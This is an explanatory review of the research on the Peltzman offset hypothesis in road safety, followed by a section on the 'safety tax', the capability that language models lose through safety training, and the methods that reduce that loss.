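In *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (1992, published in a journal the following year), Chirinko and Harper again found partial support for Peltzman's argument. Their model combined economics with research on how people perceive risk. They found an offset large enough to matter, and expected the policies of the time, which mandated more restraints but loosened speed limits, to reduce total deaths only modestly. They cautioned that their estimates were imprecise and depended heavily on the mathematical form of the equation. Peltzman's critics and defenders had mostly argued about which variables to include, but this result means that researchers could agree on the variables and still disagree about the offset.

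Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, used more data, covering 2,627 US counties in both 1970 and 1980. Keeler controlled for income, education, alcohol consumption, fuel sales, population density, access to hospitals and other differences between counties. To measure regulation, Keeler built an index of how safe the cars in each state were by design. A car from before 1966 scores 1 and one from the late 1970s scores 0.6, based on the government's estimate of their relative danger, so a state with newer cars has a lower score.

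Counties with safer cars should have proportionally fewer deaths if drivers offset none of the safety gain, and the index should have no effect if they offset all of it. Keeler found no statistically significant effect of the index in either year and read this as some support for the offset hypothesis.

The published figures support a weaker conclusion. Counting only deaths in cars, the coefficient on Keeler's index should be 0 if drivers fully offset the safety rules and about 1.3 if they don't offset them at all, because a fall in the index from 1 to 0.6 should then reduce deaths by 40%. Keeler's estimates for thinly populated counties are 18.6 in 1970 and 15.0 in 1980, with standard errors of about 26 and 22. A standard error indicates how far an estimate could easily be off by chance. These are more than fifteen times the difference between 0 and 1.3, so the test could not have distinguished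 full offset from none.

Keeler's data contain less information than the number of counties suggests. Keeler calculated the safety index for whole states and gave every county in a state the same value, so the 5,254 observations contain only about a hundred different values of the most important variable. Average car safety also differs little between states in any one year. The estimate is also sensitive to the statistical method. Before Keeler corrected for unmeasured differences between counties, the 1970 coefficient was −7.0, which taken literally would mean that places with less safe cars had fewer deaths.

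Keeler's evidence on speed limits is more informative. In 1970, when limits still varied between states, lower limits were associated with fewer deaths in densely populated counties but not in rural ones. Keeler mentions offsetting behavior as one possible reason for the rural result, along with disobedience and the theory that differences in speed between cars cause more deaths than speed itself. County totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

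### Why annual totals cannot settle the size of the offset

Peltzman estimated the effects of six variables from 19 annual observations. Several of the variables, including income, rose fairly steadily over the period. When variables move together, many combinations of effects fit the past about equally well but can give quite different projections for later years.

The effect of regulation also appears gradually, since standards apply to new cars and old ones stay on the road for years. If a device cuts deaths by 20% and a tenth of cars are replaced each year, the device would lower the national death rate by about 2% a year. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the US death rate was already falling by about 3% a year on average between 1920 and 2010. The total fall would therefore be about 5% a year with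 no offset and about 4.2% with a 40% offset. A researcher would have to detect that difference in a death rate that also responds to recessions, fuel prices, new roads and better medical care.

Evans plotted deaths per distance traveled in 12 industrialized countries from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, according to Science Serving Society. The rate of decline ranged from 4% to 10% a year across countries, but within each country a constant rate explained more than 90% of the variation. That leaves little variation for estimating the effect of any particular rule.

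A small error in the trend has a large effect on the estimated offset. Suppose the devices cut deaths by 17% and drivers did not respond. If the projected death rate falls one percentage point a year too fast, it will be about 7% too low after seven years. Actual deaths will then be only 11% below the projection, and a researcher would conclude that drivers had offset more than a third of the benefit. With an error of two points a year, the estimated offset would be about three quarters.

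Adding later years does not solve the problem, because a longer series adds events for the equation to account for as well as observations. In 1974 the United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, at the same time as other major disruptions to driving. Evans notes that death rates fell even on roads where the limit had not changed, and that researchers cannot confidently attribute this to the new limit.

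Peltzman's use of driving speed creates a different problem. If people drive faster in safer cars, then actual speeds after 1966 already include part of the offsetting behavior. An equation that uses those speeds overestimates the deaths that would have occurred without regulation, which makes regulation look more effective than it was. This error works against Peltzman's conclusion, whereas the treatment of motorcycles worked in its favor. Keeler avoided the problem by using legal speed limits instead of observed speeds.

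Maheshri and Winston prefer aggregate data to police accident reports because national and state totals cover people who did not crash as well as those who did. But a researcher can measure a rule's effect from totals only if the rule varies for reasons unrelated to other influences on safety. Federal design standards took effect for new cars nationwide at once, which left no comparable group of new cars without them. State seat belt laws offer a better comparison because they began in different years. In *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, Traynor (1993) turned to individual accident reports for a related reason, noting that factors other than offsetting behavior might have produced the earlier results.

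The studies of US totals make it seem unlikely that drivers cancel the whole benefit of the standards, because the re-estimates by Crandall and Graham and by Garbacz both found that the standards saved lives. But these studies do not show whether drivers cancel 5% of the benefit or 50%.

### What Peltzman claimed later

Even in 1975, Peltzman sometimes stated his result less strongly. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a longer version for a policy institute, described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". That is a much weaker claim than a complete offset, and later research supports it better.

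In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a 2016 interview in Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it, but he still defended the question and the theory. According to the interview, critics accept that some response occurs but disagree about its size in particular cases. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, an essay by Peltzman's colleague Randall Kroszner, also reports that Peltzman accepted some of the criticism of the data. It concludes that seat belts saved lives but that riskier driving offset part of the benefit.

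Peltzman has repeatedly denied being against seat belts. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* (2025), host Luigi Zingales asked whether the effect might only make a rule's benefits smaller than people expect, rather than eliminate them. Peltzman agreed, and said that "Wear your seat belt, please" is the usual answer to people who ask about this example.

Peltzman (2007) argued in *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* that a rule may also achieve less than it seems to because progress without regulation often brings the same benefits, only more slowly. For cars, this has some support in NHTSA's own finding that manufacturers had voluntarily added most of the new safety equipment in 1968 models. This argument and his 1975 one need separate evidence, because the first is about what manufacturers would have done without the rule and the second is about what drivers do once the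 equipment is in the car.

Henderson points out that the 1975 study was not a full cost-benefit analysis. It tested whether the law had achieved its aim of reducing deaths, and gave no value to the time people save by driving faster. However, pedestrians bear some of the added risk without saving any time.

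## Evidence from individual drivers on offsetting behavior

Records of individual drivers and cars avoid some of the problems of annual totals, but they have another problem, which is that people choose their cars. If cautious people are the first to buy a new safety device, cars with the device will crash less often even if it does nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious drivers have 4 crashes per 100 years of driving and other drivers have 8. If 80% of the people who buy the device are cautious, compared with 40% of everyone else, buyers will have 4.8 crashes per 100 years and everyone else will have 6.4, so cars with the device will look 25% safer. If the buyers then drove less carefully and had a third more crashes, the two rates would be equal, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

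Selection can also work the other way, with risky drivers seeking out safer cars. Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for offsetting behavior and adverse recruitment among drivers of airbag-equipped vehicles*, examined earlier reports that injury claims rose after car models gained driver's airbags, and that drivers with airbags were more often at fault in fatal crashes between vehicles. Both patterns would appear if airbags led drivers to take more risks, but also if risky drivers were more likely to choose cars with airbags. Hoy (2023) points out that valuing a safety device requires separating who adopts it from how it changes their driving.

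### Airbags and antilock brakes in Washington State

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) tried to make that separation in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They surveyed drivers in Washington State and matched the answers to the state's accident records for 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were still becoming common. The sample contained 1,307 drivers and 6,234 yearly observations. During those years, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

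The researchers jointly estimated whether a driver had an airbag, had antilock brakes, and had an accident of a given severity. To separate the effect of a device from the caution of its buyer, they needed an *instrument*, something that makes a person more likely to own the device but has no other connection to accidents. They used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. The second is doubtful, since someone who has already bought a car with an airbag may simply be a careful person.

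Safety-conscious drivers seemed more likely to buy the devices. For example, married and college-educated drivers were more likely to have airbags, while drivers with traits that insurers associate with risk were not. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had exchanged the extra safety for faster trips.

The data are too thin for that conclusion. Only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse, compared with 614 that damaged only property. The best estimate is that airbags reduced the chance of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. The engineering benchmark is also unclear, because the paper gives 20% in one place and "as much as 40 percent" in a footnote. The estimate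 implies no offset if the benchmark is 20%, but implies that drivers canceled half of the benefit if it is 40%. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a complete offset, but they cannot rule out the absence of any offset either. They also had no data on speed or following distance, so the faster trips are an inference.

### When drivers should offset more

The theory suggests that drivers will take more risk in response to a safety device only if they notice it, and that they should respond more to devices that improve control of the car. Better brakes make a crash less likely, which reduces all the expected harm from crashing, whereas a seat belt reduces only the injuries. The offset should also be larger for drivers who gain more from taking risks, such as racing drivers, or taxi drivers who earn more by finishing trips sooner.

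| Equipment | Does the driver notice it? | Does it improve control? | Does extra risk pay? | Expected offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | On every trip | No | A little | Small |
| Antilock brakes | In hard braking | Yes | A little; more for taxi drivers | Large |
| Stability control | Rarely | Yes | A little | Small to medium |
| Protective gear in racing | Yes | No | A great deal | Medium to large |

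### Antilock brakes and stability control

In the best-known field trial of antilock brakes, part of a Munich taxi fleet had antilock brakes and the rest had ordinary ones, but the cars were otherwise identical. Over three years, the taxis with antilock brakes crashed slightly more often. The drivers had not bought the cars, so car buyers' choices cannot explain the result. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist who argued that people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a fixed target level, concluded that the drivers had taken more risks because they trusted the brakes. His explanation has some direct support. Winston and colleagues cite a review by Alison Smiley, who reports that taxi drivers with antilock brakes left shorter gaps to the vehicle in front.

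If antilock brakes would otherwise have prevented some crashes, an unchanged crash rate means that drivers offset the whole benefit. But the brakes may have offered less benefit in traffic than engineers expected. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans notes that they clearly improve braking on a test track, but that their effect on real crash risk is less certain. Some drivers may also use them incorrectly. According to a 2004 estimate, antilock brakes reduce crashes between vehicles by 18% but increase run-off-road crashes by 35%. Drivers entering bends too fast could explain that increase, but so could drivers who brake and swerve in an emergency, because antilock brakes let them keep steering and they can steer off the road.

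Motorcycles fit the rule less well. Riders notice antilock brakes, which improve control, so the offset should be large. Yet in 2010 IIHS found that motorcycles with antilock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than the same models without them. Riders who pay extra for the brakes may already be more careful, which would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Stability control should produce a smaller offset than antilock brakes, because it acts only when a car begins to skid and many drivers never notice it. Evidence to test this is scarce. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) point out in *AI at the Wheel* that a 2023 study of stability control and fatal crashes in the United States did not compare cars with and without the device. Even a large measured benefit would not show how much drivers had offset, since the benefit might have been larger if they had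 not changed how they drove.

### Seat belts

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) studies states rather than individual drivers, but it uses measured rates of seat belt use. The data cover the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Every state except New Hampshire adopted a general belt law in that period, at different times.

A simple correlation between belt use and deaths is misleading, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. In Cohen and Einav's data, places with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which looks like offsetting behavior. Cohen and Einav therefore controlled for lasting differences between states and used seat belt laws as instruments, estimating first how much each type of law raised belt use and then how that change affected deaths. A law that lets police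 stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. A weaker law, which lets police fine unbelted drivers only if they were stopped for something else, raised it by about 11.

A 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13%. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly. The same was true of pedestrians alone, a result that avoids Robertson's objection about motorcycles. The number of accidents, available for only 17 states, did not change significantly either. In one version of the analysis, however, the stronger laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav could not explain this association, but it disappeared when they changed the mathematical form of the equation.

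These estimates do not rule out a partial offset. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, depending on the form of the equation, while the government's estimate was 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, drivers would be canceling 46% to 73% of the benefit. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to how belt use was measured. The government inferred it from people in fatal crashes, and roadside counts give a different figure.

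Deaths outside the car provide a check, because they should rise in proportion to crashes. The equation behind the lower projection rules out an increase in these deaths of more than about 6%, by the usual 95% standard. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, a 6% increase corresponds to an offset of about a third, so riskier driving cannot explain the full 73%. The equation behind the higher projection is less precise and does not rule out an offset of 46%.

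FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of the main result and records it as successful. Using data up to 2019, the replication links the stronger laws to 5 to 9% fewer deaths inside cars.

Researchers in Canada observed drivers in Newfoundland, where belt use rose from 16% to 77% when the province began to enforce a belt law, and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time and where belt use hardly changed. They recorded speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights, and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Behavior changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers became slower on expressways. An offset large enough to matter should have been visible after such a large increase in belt use. However, a 1994 experiment found that people drove faster and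 less carefully with a belt on, so some drivers may take more risks without much effect on traffic as a whole. Overall, the evidence on belts fits the rule's prediction of a small offset.

### Racing

Racing removes many of the differences that complicate studies of ordinary traffic. Russell Sobel told the Insurance Journal that racing lets researchers test how the same drivers respond to safer cars on the same tracks and in the same weather. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used races in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. The data ran from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). A 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 2% more crashes, each 10% less harmful, total harm falls by 8.2% instead of 10%, so drivers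 offset 18% of the benefit.

Later work found a somewhat larger response. The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports that Andrew Maness analyzed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. By the same calculation, the offset is at most 34%. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) studied NASCAR's requirement that drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. Econlib quotes its finding that accidents per race rose, but the requirement almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. The extra accidents also put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

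The results were very different in Formula One during its most dangerous years. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a complete offset. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. This may explain part of the difference from NASCAR, because when death is a large part of what a driver stands to lose, making crashes less deadly removes more of the reason to drive cautiously. But other changes in the sport, such as the doubling of the engine size limit in 1966, make it hard to separate the effect of safer cars from that of faster ones.

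The rule therefore fits the evidence on seat belts and on antilock brakes in taxis reasonably well, but fits racing less well. Stock-car drivers notice their protection and gain a great deal from taking risks, yet they kept most of the safety benefit, so a high payoff is evidently not enough to produce a complete offset. The cases are too few to show which of the three conditions matters most.

### What the critique of road safety research weakens

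Maheshri and Winston argue that most road safety research cannot show how a device affects safety once people respond to it. In a simulator or on a closed track, nobody risks injury or a repair bill, so drivers lack the usual reasons to be careful. Police reports record real driving, but they contain only crashes. If a device prevented half of all crashes and left the rest as severe as before, a study of the severity of reported crashes would find no benefit, because the prevented crashes would be missing from the data. It would also miss an increase in crashes among drivers who feel protected.

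Maheshri and Winston compare estimates of how well seat belts work. Crash tests and police data mostly suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of state laws find reductions of under 10%. Maheshri and Winston take the gap as a sign of how much crash tests and police data overstate the benefit, though they acknowledge that the studies measure different things.

Most of the contrast arises because the larger figures describe a belt's effect on its wearer, while the smaller ones describe a law's effect on everyone, including people who already wore belts and people who still don't. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk by 45% and nobody drives differently, a law that raises use from 30% to 41% reduces deaths by 5.7%, and one that raises it to 52% reduces them by 11.4%. Cohen and Einav estimated reductions of about 4% for the weaker laws and 6% for the stronger ones, which are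 28% and 48% smaller than predicted. Riskier driving is only one possible reason for the shortfall.

The critique weakens Kahane's total of lives saved, Traynor's findings from accident reports, Evans's work on antilock brakes, and the evidence on who was at fault in fatal crashes involving airbags. The Washington State sample avoids the problem with police data because it included drivers without accidents. But Maheshri and Winston also argue that there are almost no good instruments, because temperament affects both what people buy and how they drive. That objection applies to the ownership histories in their own 2006 paper with Mannering.

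The Munich, Newfoundland and racing studies provide stronger evidence, because the drivers faced real danger and the researchers looked at more than crashes. Maheshri and Winston themselves accept the state belt-law studies. But they go too far in dismissing crash tests and crash data as a guide to policy. These methods estimate the engineering effect, and researchers need that estimate to calculate how much of the effect drivers offset.

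### Driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems can brake automatically, keep a set distance from the car ahead, and warn drivers who drift out of their lane. They are a good test of offsetting behavior because drivers who trust them can easily pay less attention. Maheshri and colleagues studied every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed, and linked the registrations to police accident reports.

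To deal with selection, the researchers compared versions of the same model. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for example, gained driver assistance in model year 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version did not have it during the study. The method assumes that people did not suddenly start buying the expensive version for its safety systems. Two checks support this: buyers' characteristics changed little when the systems became available, and the crash rates of people who later bought such cars moved in parallel with those of other drivers before the switch.

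| Type of accident | Change when driver assistance was available |
|---|---|
| All single-vehicle accidents | −14% |
| All multivehicle accidents | −11% |
| Fatal single-vehicle accidents | −32% |
| Fatal multivehicle accidents | −1% (plausible range −22% to +28%) |

The fall in crash rates is therefore net of any change in drivers' behavior. The study did not measure attention, so it cannot show whether drivers looked at their phones more often, or how large the reduction would have been if they had not. The offset could have been zero or substantial.

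The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Maheshri and colleagues reported that driver assistance reduced all accidents by over 50% and fatal ones by nearly two thirds. Such a large revision suggests the result depends heavily on how the researchers match cars and build the comparison. The published estimates may also be somewhat low, because the researchers counted a car as having the system if it was available, even if it was only optional.

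A much larger study also found a benefit. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and reports that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes. It relies on police crash reports, so part of the critique applies to it. The two results are compatible because rear-end crashes are only one type of accident. If they were a quarter of all accidents, halving them would reduce the total by 12.5%.

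### The range of plausible offsets

For equipment that protects people in a crash, the better studies are consistent with an offset of zero to about half of the engineering effect. The best evidence for the low end comes from Newfoundland. The high end assumes that riskier driving explains the whole shortfall in the belt-law studies, and the stock-car estimates of 18% and 34% fall in between. The range is wider for devices that help drivers avoid crashes. The Munich taxi data suggest that drivers can cancel all the benefit of better brakes, while the Texas data show that they did not do so with driver assistance.

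## Capability lost when a model is trained to be safe

Engineers can't isolate safety training the way they can remove an airbag from a car and weigh it, because the training changes weights that also hold the model's other skills. Researchers instead test the model before and after the training. They report losses ranging from almost nothing to two thirds of the model's accuracy, depending mostly on the training examples and how tightly developers limit changes to the weights.

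### How training for safety damages other skills

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, software calculates a *gradient*, which tells it how fast the error on the current examples would grow if each weight increased. It then moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient for safety examples and h the gradient for another skill, such as algebra. A safety step of size η changes the algebra error by about

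−η × (g · h),

where g · h means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. If g · h is positive, the step improves both skills. If it is negative, the model becomes safer and worse at algebra.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its safety error is g = (3, 1) while the gradient of its algebra error is h = (−1, 1). Then g · h = −3 + 1 = −2. A gradient descent step on the safety error, with step size 0.01, lowers that error by about 0.10 and raises the algebra error by about 0.02. Real models have billions of weights, and small increases like this can add up over many steps.

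*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this interference the root cause of the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues consider it one important cause, alongside poor training data, badly chosen objectives and optimizer settings.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss to the style of the training text. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so they differ in wording and length from what the model would write itself. A model that learns to imitate them may also start to reason differently about mathematics. This explanation is compatible with the one based on interference, because unfamiliar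 text probably requires larger changes to the weights, which makes interference more likely.

### Early results

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a very light form of alignment. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question. This lowered the programming scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion weights. Scores fell slightly on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce capability more.

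GPT-3 got worse at several standard tests when OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that its score on SQuADv2, a reading test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0, and its score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6. Mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning raised the scores to 69.9 and 36.8. In experiments on a smaller model, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers did not fully restore the scores, even at 100 times its usual strength.

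The mixing roughly doubled the length of this training stage, which still used less than 2% of the computing needed to pre-train GPT-3. However, these results provide little evidence about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse requests, because OpenAI put helpfulness first in this training and the finished model would give tips on shoplifting.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the loss as it developed in a model with 3 billion weights. As the model earned more reward for helpful and harmless answers, its translation and reading scores kept falling, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, including stopping early and penalizing large changes to the weights. The best was to average the model's weights from before and after the training:

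new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after,

where α is between 0 and 1. A lower α preserves more of the old skills but gives up more of the alignment. Averaging gave the best compromise between the two, but did not remove the need to compromise.

### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured much larger losses in reasoning models. They started with three open ones, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. Other teams had made all three by giving reasoning training to the same 32-billion-weight model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets:

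- *DirectRefusal*, which they built themselves, pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal.
- *SafeChain* contains long chains of reasoning that another model wrote.

They measured accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had another AI model judge the answers. The main results, in percent, are for s1.1-32B:

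| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's accuracy by about 23 points but made it much more likely to answer harmful questions. Safety training with DirectRefusal took only about ten minutes on eight processors and almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. For every 10-point drop in harmful answers, the model lost about 5 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 2.4 with SafeChain.

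The loss from SafeChain is less certain than the loss from DirectRefusal. AIME24 has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, so three more wrong answers there account for nearly half of the 7-point loss.

The other two models, which Huang and colleagues tested only on GPQA, lost about 15 points each with DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effects varied more. It lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and reduced its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, and that model's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain text, so the text's style was close to its own.

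They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the experiment is too narrow to support that. Neither dataset included ordinary questions, so nothing in this last stage rewarded the model for staying good at mathematics. DirectRefusal also taught it to think briefly and then decline, which is close to the opposite of what a hard problem requires. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban more reasonably recommend measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

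### Rewriting the examples in the model's own style

Xie and colleagues tested the explanation based on style. Before safety training, they had the model restate each safety example in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer. Software checked each rewrite and restored the original if the rewrite was too long or commented on the instruction instead of following it. They then trained the model as usual. They used this method on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, s1.1-7B's average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and knowledge was 57.8%.

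| Safety dataset | Accuracy after original examples | Accuracy after rewritten examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Training on the rewritten examples made the model nearly as safe as training on the originals. With DirectRefusal, its average safety score was 96.3% after the rewritten examples and 99.5% after the originals, compared with 38.3% before any safety training. The gap was largest on disguised harmful requests, where the scores were 91.2% and 98.8%.

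In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many the model rewrote. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. This is good evidence that the form of the examples matters, but style may not be the only reason. The model probably also lengthened DirectRefusal's short reasoning when restating it, which would explain why rewriting helped so much less with STAR-1, whose examples already contain careful reasoning.

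A developer may also need only a few examples. Ten raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already recognize harmful requests and only had to learn to act on this. Ulurmak and Kurban discuss a related hypothesis that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. They caution that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that other skills are unaffected.

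### Removing the harmful part of each update

Sun and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, change the training steps instead of the examples. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose the skills to protect and collect a small set of examples for each. Sun and colleagues used about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Calculate the gradient for each set. These gradients show which changes to the weights would affect the protected skills most.
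3. Convert the gradients into directions at right angles to one another, leaving out any that nearly repeat an earlier one.
4. At each safety step, calculate the safety gradient and subtract the part that lies along the protected directions.
5. Update the weights with what remains, and recalculate the protected directions every few steps, because they change as the model does.

For one protected skill, the fourth step is

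new g = g − (g · h ÷ h · h) × h.

In the two-weight example, g · h is −2 and h · h is 2, so the new gradient is (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). Its dot product with h is zero, so the algebra error stays the same to a first approximation. A step of size 0.01 now lowers the safety error by 0.08 instead of 0.10, which is 80% of the original progress.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Sun and colleagues trained first on safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongREJECT measures how safely a model handles harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well it follows precise instructions. The last column is the unweighted average of the six general tests in the study.

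| Method | StrongREJECT | IFEval | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 51.8 |
| Averaging the weights | 73.4 | 60.4 | 54.5 |
| Mixing in general examples | 73.2 | 56.9 | 54.1 |
| Low-rank updates | 100.0 | 29.4 | 42.9 |
| Removing the overlap with protected skills | 97.1 | 64.0 | 55.0 |

The method reduced the average tax from 5.1 points to 1.9 without making the model less safe on StrongREJECT. The older remedies of averaging weights and mixing in general data recovered almost as much capability, but lowered safety by more than 20 points. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the tax fell from 6.3 points to 1.4, but the StrongREJECT score also fell, from 99.9 to 94.5.

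Sun and colleagues' summary figure makes the improvement look broader than it was. It averages the percentage changes on ten tests of safety and capability, and rises from 34.0% to 42.7% with the new method. About 86% of that increase comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model scored 3.3 on SimpleQA before training, 0.5 after ordinary training and 3.0 with the new method. Because the starting score was so low, the 2.5-point recovery is a large percentage change.

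The method also protects only the skills that the developer thinks to include. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the model scored 73.5 before safety training, 72.1 after ordinary safety training and 70.6 after safety training with the method. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness in another experiment, the model lost more of its factual accuracy. In their comparison, the protection also lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so the developer keeps some capability in exchange for slower development.

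Low-rank updates, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones fixed, caused the largest losses in the table above. But when Xie and colleagues combined them with rewritten examples, average safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning accuracy did not fall (57.8% before, 59.2% after). Limiting how many weights can change is evidently not enough to protect a model's skills if the training examples differ greatly from its usual behavior.

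### Rewards that software can check

Sun and colleagues combine several remedies in *SAVeR²*, which uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety, mathematics, programming and general questions. Software checks mathematical answers against known results and runs the model's programs to see whether they work. For harmful requests, another AI model scores whether the reasoning considers safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer offers a useful alternative. The rewards for mathematics and programming are therefore easier to check than those for safety.

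The method also corrects the gradient, but only when safety and reasoning conflict, so the model keeps the benefit of any safety step that also helps reasoning.

| Model size (billions of weights) | General average before | General average after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| 14 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
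| 671 | – | – | 86.6 | 85.3 |

On the 7-billion-weight model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general performance fell by less than a point. This is a much better trade-off than Huang and colleagues found, but the paper overstates it by describing the tax as effectively eliminated. The same model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, though gains on other tests largely offset this in the overall score. MMLU scores fell at three of the four model sizes.

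The gradient correction seems to account for only a small part of the result. Without it, the 7-billion-weight model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 lower on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the reasoning questions lowered the scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points. Practice on the old skills was at least as important as protecting them from interference.

### Smaller interventions

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, modestly safer with almost no measured loss of capability. They used only 30 training questions, half of them harmless. At each step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the model's weights toward those of the better copies. It also pulls the weights back toward their starting values.

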